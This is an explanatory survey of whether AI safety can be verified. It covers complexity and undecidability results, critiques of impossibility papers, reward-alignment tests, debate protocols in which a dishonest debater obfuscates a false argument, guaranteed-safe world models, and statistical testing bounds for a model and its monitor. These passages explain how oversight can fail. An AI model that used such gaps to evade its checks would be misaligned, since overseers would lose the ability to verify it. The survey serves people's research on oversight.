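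Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. However, they define containment as stopping a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to run otherwise. A controller that blocks every program it cannot verify as harmless would prevent harm, but would also block some harmless programs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also notes that their proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

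They acknowledge that people can verify restricted kinds of program, but argue that a superintelligence would have to be able to simulate any computation, which would make those methods useless. That doesn't follow for every kind of harm, because a robot whose arm cannot reach the letters can run any program without ever throwing a letter away.

### Finite networks

Real computers have finite memory, so checking them is decidable in principle. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A computer that tested 10^18 inputs a second would need 10^4982 seconds to try them all.

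Finding out whether a finite computer will stop on a single input takes only about twice its memory, not a much bigger computer, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so if it runs for longer than 2^M steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. The checker needs M bits to simulate the machine and about M more to count the steps. The obstacle is time, since even a machine with 100 bits can run for about 10^30 steps before it stops or repeats a state.

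Neural networks have structure that lets a checker avoid trying every input. A *ReLU network* consists of units that each compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with 0. A unit is active when its sum is positive, and once we know which units are active, the whole network is a linear function. A list of the active units is therefore enough to prove that an allowed input can produce a forbidden output, because linear programming can use the list to find such an input quickly. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns of active units.

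*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether any input makes a neural network violate a safety property is NP-complete, so deciding whether the network is safe is coNP-complete. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

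A short construction shows why one layer is enough. Represent each variable in a 3-SAT formula by an input between 0 and 1. For the clause "x or y or z", compute

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z),

which equals 1 if x + y + z is at least 1 and is smaller otherwise. For "not x", use 1 − x in place of x. Then add |x − 1/2| − 1/2 for each variable, which two units can compute. This is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and negative in between. The total reaches the number of clauses exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and the values satisfy the whole formula. Checking that the output never gets that high therefore means checking that the formula has no solution.

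For the formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", the output reaches 2 at x = 1 and y = 0. At x = y = 1/2, both clauses score 1, but the extra terms subtract 1, so the output is only 1 and this fractional assignment does not count as a solution.

Some networks can be checked in practice despite these theorems. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that older solvers may have to try every combination of active and inactive units, while the Reluplex algorithm delays splitting into cases as long as possible. Its running time can still grow exponentially, but Katz and colleagues used it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

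### Transformers and inputs of any length

Language models use the *transformer* architecture, in which each position in a text collects information from other positions through *attention*. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified class in which each position attends to exactly one other position in each layer. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it, whether or not P = NP. If "accepts" means "produces a forbidden response", this decision is a safety check.

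Their proof encodes a tiling as a text that lists the tiles row by row, each with its column number in binary. The transformer attends to the previous tile to check that neighbours in a row match, and to the most recent tile with the same column number to check that neighbours in a column match. With n binary digits it can check a grid with 2^n columns, although its size grows only polynomially with n. It accepts exactly the valid tilings, so deciding whether it accepts any input means deciding whether a valid tiling exists.

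The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can have at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is about 10^308 for n = 10. A forbidden response can therefore exist even when the input that triggers it is too long for anyone to write down.

Bergsträßer and colleagues also cite a stronger result. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is undecidable for transformers with only two attention layers, provided that numerical precision can increase with the length of the text. Such a transformer can count symbols and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, it could accept only texts in which the square of the number of a's is one more than twice the square of the number of b's, such as a text with three a's and two b's. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers,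 so none can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts any text.

Both results depend on allowing texts of any length. If a model reads at most 1,000 tokens, any violation fits into 1,000 tokens, and someone can confirm it by running the model once. Checking a rule about single responses is then a coNP problem again. This limit helps less with agents. Melo and colleagues point out that putting a language model in a loop can produce a system that is not guaranteed to stop, even though each call to the model finishes.

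### Does allowing a small error help?

Several recent papers use results like these to argue that alignment is impossible to verify. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that checking stays intractable even if a developer accepts a small error rate. The proof turns a formula with m true-or-false variables into a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. Checking that the policy is always safe then means checking that the formula is always true, which is coNP-complete. If the formula is ever false, the policy is unsafe on at least one of the 2^m inputs, so the theorem covers every tolerated error rate below 2^(−m).

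Yao argues that high-stakes uses need an error rate of about 10^(−9), and that this falls in the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. But once m reaches 30, 2^(−m) is less than 10^(−9), so the theorem no longer applies at that error rate. For smaller m, there are at most 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all.

Exact checks can also be hard at higher error rates, since we could add known failures until a policy's error rate is right at the limit. But these checks are hard because they must distinguish error rates that differ by as little as 2^(−m), and differences that small rarely matter. Random tests can distinguish rates that are clearly different.

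Yao also claims that ReLU networks that are safe by a margin ε have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training would almost never find one. The proof shows that a small change to the weights can reduce the margin. But if the margin is above ε, a small enough change leaves it above ε, so nearby networks are also safe and the volume is not zero. For example, suppose a network computes max(0, wx + b) for x between 0 and 1, and only outputs of 1 or more are unsafe. Every choice of w and b between 0 and 0.4 keeps the output at 0.8 or below, and these choices fill an area of 0.16. In Yao's own simulation, a small but nonzero share of random policies (0.372% of 50,000) met a hazard limit of 1%. Yao's further conclusions about training paths and learning from finite data assume zero volume, so they are unsupported.

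Yao argues that worst-case hardness matters in practice because a capable AI would seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But the coNP theorem is about the systems that are hardest to check, and a system can be dangerous on rare inputs without being among them. The theorem therefore doesn't support Yao's conclusion that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible".

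### Reading a system or only testing it

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can have all three of the following properties:

- *Soundness*: it never approves a misaligned system.
- *Completeness*: it approves every aligned system.
- *Tractability*: it runs in polynomial time.

For ReLU networks, this follows from the theorem of Katz and colleagues if P ≠ NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not in this second group, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

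Agarwal also argues, on statistical grounds, that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and that an aligned system and a misaligned one may behave identically on all of them. This holds for a verifier that can only test a system from outside, however powerful its computer, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including its parameters.

In the paper's main example, a system outputs 1 for numbers above a threshold θ and 0 for all others, and it is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 agree on every input outside the gap between them. A verifier that can read the system only has to compare θ with 0.05. Even one that cannot read it could test the input 0.05, which settles the question unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's formal bound avoids this problem because the standard for alignment is chosen after the verifier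 has chosen its tests.

The same problem undermines Agarwal's claim that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP. If P = NP, a verifier could check a ReLU network from its weights in polynomial time, without testing any inputs.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. A fast, sound method certified at most 49% of the region in which the network was supposed to be safe, and Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theory. But an exact check would be quick, because the hidden units divide the input plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each. The method's rough estimates therefore explain the 49% figure better than any theorem does.

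The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed argument. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which inputs and specification the claim covers, how much error it allows, and what it leaves out. But the paper's title is too strong, because a sound and fast verifier that rejects some aligned systems can still issue valid certificates for others.

### Systems that modify themselves

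A certificate for a system may not apply after the system changes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. For a class of such rules, the paper proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

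Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. The paper's example is a counterexample. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification makes it answer only the input 0. A safe program therefore always becomes unsafe, so an algorithm can answer "no" every time. The original question is undecidable only because it includes programs whose current status is unknown.

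The conclusion does hold for some other modifications. Suppose a program is safe if it gives an acceptable answer to input 0, and each modification makes it treat input 0 as it previously treated input 1. A program that is safe today could give any answer to input 1, and no algorithm can predict that answer for every program.

A system can have a lasting certificate of safety even if its behaviour never stops changing, contrary to the paper's broader claim. Suppose the household assistant rewrites itself every evening, switching between a program that only dusts and one that only waters plants. Two short proofs show that it will never throw away a letter.

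Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because an adequate supervisor would have to be equally general and would need a supervisor of its own. This assumes that the supervisor must predict the other system's behaviour. The supervisor could instead require a proof of safety and check it, which a small, fixed program can do. The paper itself describes this approach and says checking remains fast, though the supervised system would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

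### Proving that one particular system is safe

The main reply to these impossibility results is that they concern procedures that must work for every system in a large class. Rice's theorem implies that every proposed verifier fails on some program, but another verifier may succeed on that program. Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that developers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from components and operations with proven properties. They therefore recommend building the guarantee into a system's design, for example by replacing any output that a trusted judge rejects, instead of verifying an arbitrary system afterwards.

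Gumbau Mezquita objects that even when systems are finite and halt, checking is possible only for one fixed configuration at a time. The objection relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. But this theorem also concerns a procedure that must handle every case. A single proof can still cover infinitely many configurations, just as one proof shows that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

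Some safe systems cannot be proved safe in a given formal theory. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in standard arithmetic and throws away a letter if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the program never throws away a letter. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so proving this program safe requires stronger assumptions. A developer who needs a proof of safety can build a different system that has one.

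Choosing a system that comes with a proof also requires a rule that someone can state and check. Melo and colleagues regard defining their judge as the main practical difficulty. A judge that must run quickly has further limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites cryptographic results by Ball and colleagues showing that efficient filters cannot reliably catch harmful inputs or outputs in every case.

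Developers of language models usually train a large network before checking whether it is safe. The hardness theorems are worst-case results, so they don't show whether such networks are hard to check. Verification tools have made considerable progress on simpler networks, but Bergsträßer and colleagues say the tools still largely cannot handle transformers.

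## Restrictions that make checking feasible

A system is easier to verify if people assume more about it, limit what it can do, have a machine more powerful than the verifier supply a proof, or check the system against a model of the world, though each approach has its own drawbacks.

### A driving test for robots

Brown and colleagues look for a short test that any robot could take, like a driving test. They assume the robot is *rational*, meaning it takes only actions that maximise its own reward function. They also assume that this reward function and the owner's are weighted sums of the same known features.

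Suppose a cleaning robot's reward depends only on how many squares of bare floor and carpet it crosses. Its owner counts each bare square as a cost of 1 and each carpet square as a cost of 3. To get from the hall to its charger, the robot can cross two carpet squares or four bare ones, and the owner prefers the bare floor, at a cost of 4 instead of 6. From the study, it can cross one carpet square or five bare ones, and the owner prefers the carpet, at a cost of 3 instead of 5. If a bare square costs the robot f and a carpet square costs it c, it is certain to make both choices correctly exactly when

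4f < 2c and c < 5f.

The robot is therefore aligned if its cost for carpet is between two and five times its cost for bare floor. These reward functions form the *aligned reward set*, which contains every reward function whose optimal policies are all optimal for the owner too. A robot with costs of 1 for bare floor and 4 for carpet is in the set, although its reward function differs from the owner's. A robot with costs of 1 and 2 is not, because both routes from the hall are optimal for it, so it might take the carpet. A robot that gets no reward for anything is also excluded, since every policy is optimal for it.

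In general, the robot's weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is best for the owner and every worse action b. Φ(s, a) lists the expected discounted total of each feature when the robot takes action a and then follows the owner's best policy. Many of these inequalities are redundant. A third room with a choice between one carpet square and ten bare ones would add only c < 10f, which the study already guarantees. Linear programming removes such duplicates, and the remaining inequalities work as a test for any rational robot with the same features.

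| What the tester can ask about | Questions needed with 20 features |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | At most 20 |
| The long-run value it expects from a state or action | At most 80, if each action has at most three possible outcomes |
| Which of two sequences of events it prefers | A number that grows with the logarithm of the precision required |
| Which action it takes in a chosen state | No finite number is enough for certainty |

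The proof for the last row uses a robot that acts at random. If it picks an acceptable action with probability p on each question, it passes all n questions with probability p^n, which is positive whenever p is. A tester who could read the robot's action probabilities, instead of only seeing its actions, could check a small MDP exactly by going through every state.

In one gridworld, a robot gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each ordinary square and 50 for each water square. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot. One checked that it would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary squares, and the other that it would rather cross ordinary squares than water. On random grids, tests based on reward weights or preferences made no mistakes, as the theory predicts. Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing states in which to ask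 the robot for an action. The most accurate method chose states along informative routes and was nearly perfect. Another used fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The third chose states where a bad action would lose many points, and it needed more questions on larger grids even when the reward function was equally simple.

Researchers used a driving simulation to test the case where the owner can't write down a reward function. They collected preferences between pairs of routes and turned them into a test. With simulated preferences, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one needed only six questions. But a reward function counted as aligned if it produced the right answers to a much longer list of preference questions, so this result doesn't directly measure how well a robot would drive. In a pilot study with the researchers' own preferences, accuracy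 peaked at 72% on a set of reward functions chosen to be roughly half aligned. The researchers judged alignment in the pilot by whether the resulting route looked reasonable, and concede that this ignores situations a reasonable driver would rarely reach.

### Two tests for infinitely many environments

Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can verify near-alignment in infinitely many environments. The environments must share states and rewards, but their actions, outcomes and starting points can differ. The tester rescales the owner's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In both test environments, the robot can stay in its current state forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise.

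If the owner's reward for a state is R(s), the first test sets α = R(s) − ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor, and the robot should stay. The second sets α = R(s) + ε(1 − γ)/2, and the robot should gamble. For example, if γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and R(s) = 0.6, the robot should refuse a 55% chance of the best state but accept a 65% chance. If it chooses correctly in both tests for every state, its rescaled rewards are all within 0.05 of the owner's. Its loss is then at most 1 point, out of a possible total of 10, in any environment with these states and this discount factor.

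This test can also fail robots that are good enough. A robot that misjudges one state by 0.08 and gets the rest right would fail, even though it can never lose more than 0.8 points. Both tests also require a complete policy. With a million states, the robot has to give about two million answers, and the owner must know the reward for every state.

The assumption about features is harder to satisfy than the short tests suggest. If the cleaning robot also gets a reward for shredding letters, it can answer both questions about floors correctly and still shred letters, because the tester's list of features leaves them out. Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network can learn complicated features, and that robots can detect when their own features don't explain what a person tells them. But here the robot already has the feature, and the tester's list is missing it. Questions about rewards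 and preferences also assume that the robot answers truthfully.

### Systems that always stop

A developer can instead restrict the system itself. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that are certain to stop. A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always stops. If its input has L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^L inputs, so Rice's theorem is no longer an obstacle.

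Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model normally writes until it produces an end marker, which it might never do, and some reasoning methods suppress the marker to extend the model's reasoning. A counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps restores the guarantee.

Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, but this also requires a limit on input size. For any program M, we can build an assistant that takes a number n, runs M for up to n steps, and throws away a letter if M halts within that time. This assistant always halts, but no algorithm can determine for every M whether it would ever throw away a letter, because that depends on whether M ever halts.

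They also suggest giving the system a reason to stop, by subtracting a cost that grows over time:

U(t, s) = R(s) − α · e^(βt).

With rewards of at most 100, α = 1 and β = 0.01 per step, the cost exceeds any possible reward after 461 steps. This works only if the system really maximises U, which is part of what the checker needs to find out. A counter outside the system's control doesn't depend on the system's goals.

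Guaranteed halting makes a check possible, but not necessarily fast. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that a system that always halts can still be misaligned. They recommend limits low enough to make checking practical, such as 2^80 steps and about 32 final states for specialists to inspect. A computer that ran 10^18 steps a second would need two weeks to run 2^80 steps. A step limit also rules out tasks that need longer runs. A system can meet the halting requirement even if the effects of its actions continue after it stops, as when a robot turns on an oven and then halts.

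### Checking a limited period

In the work on corrigibility, Nayebi proposes checking any system, but only for its next H steps. The verifier repeatedly simulates the system and its environment for H steps and adds random noise to each result to protect privacy. The system counts as safe if the estimated share of runs with a violation is below one quarter. Nayebi intends H to be as long as modern safety tests, which cover thousands of tokens.

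According to the theorem, this procedure can determine in randomised polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. The proof doesn't establish that, because a system that violates a rule in 10% of runs would almost always pass if the verifier ran enough simulations. No other fast procedure could do it either, unless 3-SAT has a fast randomised algorithm. To see why, suppose the environment gives each variable in a 3-SAT formula a random value, and the assistant throws away a letter only if those values satisfy the formula. The probability of a violation is then zero exactly when the formula has no solution.

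The procedure can reliably distinguish systems that never violate the rule from those that violate it at least half the time. Lowering this threshold would make the check stricter but require more simulations. A system that behaves well for H steps and badly afterwards passes. The verifier could repeat the check every H steps, but each simulation would have to start from the system's actual situation at that point.

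Nayebi also describes the check as a *zero-knowledge proof*, which reveals only whether the system is safe. But in the construction, the developer sends no messages and the verifier runs the whole test, so the verifier must be able to simulate the system. This would be a drawback for a developer who wants to keep a model private.

### Proofs by conversation

Some claims that have no known short certificate can still be checked through an *interactive proof*, in which a verifier with limited computing time asks random questions of a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. The prover can convince the verifier of any true claim but has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

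For example, suppose a prover says how many of the four ways to assign true or false to x and y satisfy the formula "x or y". The right answer is three. Writing true as 1 and false as 0 turns the formula into g(x, y) = x + y − xy, so the claim is about the sum of g over all four cases. The conversation goes as follows:

1. The prover sends a formula in x alone, which should equal g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The correct one is x + 1.
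2. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total. For x + 1 they add up to 3. A prover that claims the total is 4 must send something else, such as 2x + 1.
3. The verifier picks a random value for x, such as 7, and asks the prover to justify the formula's value there. The correct formula gives 8 and the false one gives 15. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a prover that sent a false formula in step 1 almost always has to defend another false claim.
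4. They do the same for y. The verifier then puts both random values into g and checks the final claim itself.

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers short. With 100 variables, adding up every case would take about 10^30 steps, but the verifier checks only 100 short polynomials. If each polynomial has degree at most 10 and the prime is about 10^12, the verifier accepts a false claim with a probability of at most one in a billion.

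According to *Lecture Notes 22*, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed on 13 December 1989 that counting problems have interactive proofs. Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir extended the result to all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that these are exactly the problems with interactive proofs. The easier half of the proof shows that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. A computer can calculate the best prover's chance of success by searching the tree of possible conversations one branch at a time, much as it can for a POMDP.

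This result and the planning theorems together imply that a weak checker could verify that a policy is near-optimal. Deciding whether a finite-horizon POMDP has a policy worth at least B is in PSPACE, and so is deciding whether it has none. A powerful enough prover could therefore convince the checker that no policy is worth more than a certain amount. If the policy being tested is a short, fast program, the prover could also convince the checker of its value. The two exchanges together would show that the policy is within ε of the best, even though checking this without a prover is PSPACE-hard.

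The checker needs an explicit model, including the probabilities of all events and a reward that represents what the person wants. Someone also has to build a prover that can solve very hard planning problems. And the proof would not show how well the model describes a real household.

### Debate

Barrington and Maciel (2000) observe in *Lecture 14* that interactive proofs can settle the same questions as games between two clever opponents. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using such a game to supervise AI in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges who is right. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving et al. proved that with optimal play, a judge with polynomial computing time can settle any PSPACE question.

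For example, in a debate over a quantified formula, one debater argues that the formula is true and picks values for the "there is" variables, while the other argues that it is false and picks values for the "for every" variables. The judge only has to check whether the final values satisfy the formula. If both play perfectly, the first debater wins exactly when the formula is true.

The judge may not need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for problems debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits a judge must read grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. If a circuit with about a million gates can compute the answer, 23 bits are enough. But these results don't cover how much computation the debaters need to find the right arguments.

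A debater who knows a claim is false can still lose if he can't find the error. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A standard test quickly shows Bob that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. To win, he must pick the range that contains one, and do so again each time Alice divides it further. Without a fast way to factor the number, he would have to guess about 300 digits, so Alice wins even though she doesn't know where the error is either.

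This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it arose naturally in Barnes's experiments. Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier version of debate, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater then needs only a reasonable amount of computing. But a programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every part of a program works, whereas ordinary debate explores only the parts in dispute.

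### Making the opponent give probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate* focuses on the disputed parts of a claim. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's probabilities are, but only if she correctly identifies the direction of the error.

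Bob can now estimate the probability that each claim is true instead of finding the flaw. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. The computation he needs relative to Alice is proportional to q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims. This factor is 1,536 for three claims and about 10 billion for ten, so Alice can't use many claims at once.

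An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to change the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, overturning any one of those 50 changes the conclusion, so ρ = 50.

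If Alice is right but has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail, because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. Their guarantee against dishonest arguments does not require stability, but it holds only on average across questions. Alice could therefore win with a false answer to a rare and important question. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which they have since corrected.

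*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each question. Alice states which of the smaller claims are true. Bob can either win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes or pick one of her claims at random to examine. If she says that two thirds of the studies support a drug when most do not, at least a quarter of the studies she cites as support don't support it, so checking one of them at random exposes a lie at least 25% of the time. Bob doesn't need to know where the lies are or how Alice chose her argument.

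With ρ = 4 and five levels of argument, Bob catches a lie in at least one of every 1,024 debates on average, so about 3,100 debates are enough for 95% confidence. If every claim rested on 99 others, checking the whole argument would mean examining about 9.5 billion claims. The number of debates grows as ρ^d for d levels. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using judgements without assuming anything about how they relate to one another.

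This limits what debate can do for safety rules. The claim that a household assistant won't throw away a letter in any of a million situations depends on all million answers being right, so ρ is a million. Repeatedly splitting the situations in half reduces ρ to 2 but requires 20 levels, and 2^20 is again about a million. A developer would need a better argument, such as a proof that the assistant's arm can't reach the letters. Debate saves the most work when many independent pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but a list of situations that must all be safe has no such redundancy.

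All these protocols also rely on people to judge the final, simplest claims correctly. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, an honest debater can lose.

### Checking a system against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes an approach, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, that requires a proof about a system's effects on the world, not just its outputs. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

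For the household assistant, the world model might describe how its arm moves objects and where people leave their letters. The specification might require the chance of losing a letter to stay below one in a million per year. A powerful AI system that nobody trusts could search for the proof, because a small program can check it. The proof might cover only a simple controller that can override the assistant, since such a controller would be easier to analyse than a large neural network.

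Melo and colleagues see their proposal as complementary to one by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would build such systems from components with proven safety properties and run them on hardware that enforces the rules.

The main objection is that the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. If the model assumes that all letters come in envelopes, the proof does not cover postcards. If a proof shows that the chance of losing a letter is below one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong, the overall risk could be as high as 1%, and a stronger proof would not reduce it. A model of a robot arm may be accurate enough, but nobody has a comparable model of how a conversation affects someone's beliefs or of how a society responds to a new technology.

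Supporters of the approach reply that the model can leave things out and can be deliberately pessimistic. It can also include many possible accounts of the world instead of a single best guess, with the system required to be safe under all the plausible ones. People can inspect and test an explicit model, whereas the assumptions inside a neural network are hard to see. Engineers can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple, safe controller when the two diverge.

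These measures make the guarantee less fragile, but each has limits. A more pessimistic model rules out more useful actions, and an assistant that must treat every object as a possible letter may never be able to take out the rubbish. A collection of models helps only if at least one of them is close enough to the truth. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a system of this kind, and Nayebi notes that a checker can replay its belief updates. Replaying them would confirm that the system updated its beliefs correctly, but not that it started with a good enough set of models. Monitoring works only if the warning comes before the damage, so it suits a robot that drifts slowly off course better than one that can destroy a letter in a single movement.

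## What a finite number of tests can establish

Someone who can't prove that a system is safe can still run it many times and count its failures. Suppose the system fails on each use with probability p, independently of every other use. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, we ask which p would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

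(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three* in statistics, if n tests produce no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts in the first two rows below.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
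|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system that passes 10,000 tests might never fail, but a system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses also has a 37% chance of passing them all.

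The rule assumes that the developer chooses n in advance. Suppose a system fails in 1% of uses, and after each failure the developer makes a useless repair and starts counting again. The developer will get 299 clean tests in a row after about 1,900 tests on average, and could then wrongly claim a failure rate below 1%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid whenever the developer stops testing. It leaves out kinds of failure already seen, since developers can repair or prepare for those. Li, Hays and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the next one had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new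 kind. If there had been no failures, 29 sessions would have been enough for a simple 10% bound.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers worked with these numbers long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that airliner systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

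In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Running one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the developer needs a new failure-free record before trusting the repaired program.

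Another idea is to combine parts that check one another. Suppose 3,000 clean tests show that an AI model misbehaves at most once in 1,000 uses, and another 3,000 show that a monitor makes a mistake at most once in 1,000. If their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in a million uses. Showing this directly would take three million tests. But *R-BED* points out that without independence, the joint failure rate can be as high as the smaller of the two rates, here one in 1,000.

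Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. An unusual request could likewise cause both a model and its monitor to fail.

Language models are much cheaper to test than aircraft. At one cent each, three billion tests would cost $30 million. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when testing is cheap, doubts about the test equipment and the judge of the results matter more. If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper bound that the rule of three gives for the failure rate doubles. If it wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 tests, three billion tests without a real failure would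 produce 300,000 false alarms for people to check.

### When earlier evidence can tighten the bound

The probability that the failure rate is below a 95% bound depends partly on what the tester had reason to believe before testing, so it need not be 95%. In one convenient model, earlier evidence counts as b additional failure-free tests, and n new ones reduce the bound to about 3/(b + n). Claiming a rate below one in a billion therefore requires b + n to be about three billion, and after 10,000 failure-free tests, nearly all of that would have to come from earlier evidence.

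Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same conclusion for hours of operation. If an observer starts with no information and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After t₀ hours without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of running another t₀ hours without one. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without a failure only if they believed almost as much before testing.

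Such a belief is legitimate if it rests on evidence about this system or ones known to behave like it. A long record for an earlier version counts only if there is good reason to think the changes did not introduce new failures. Engineers can often give such a reason for a mechanical part, but making a small change to software or retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in unexpected places.

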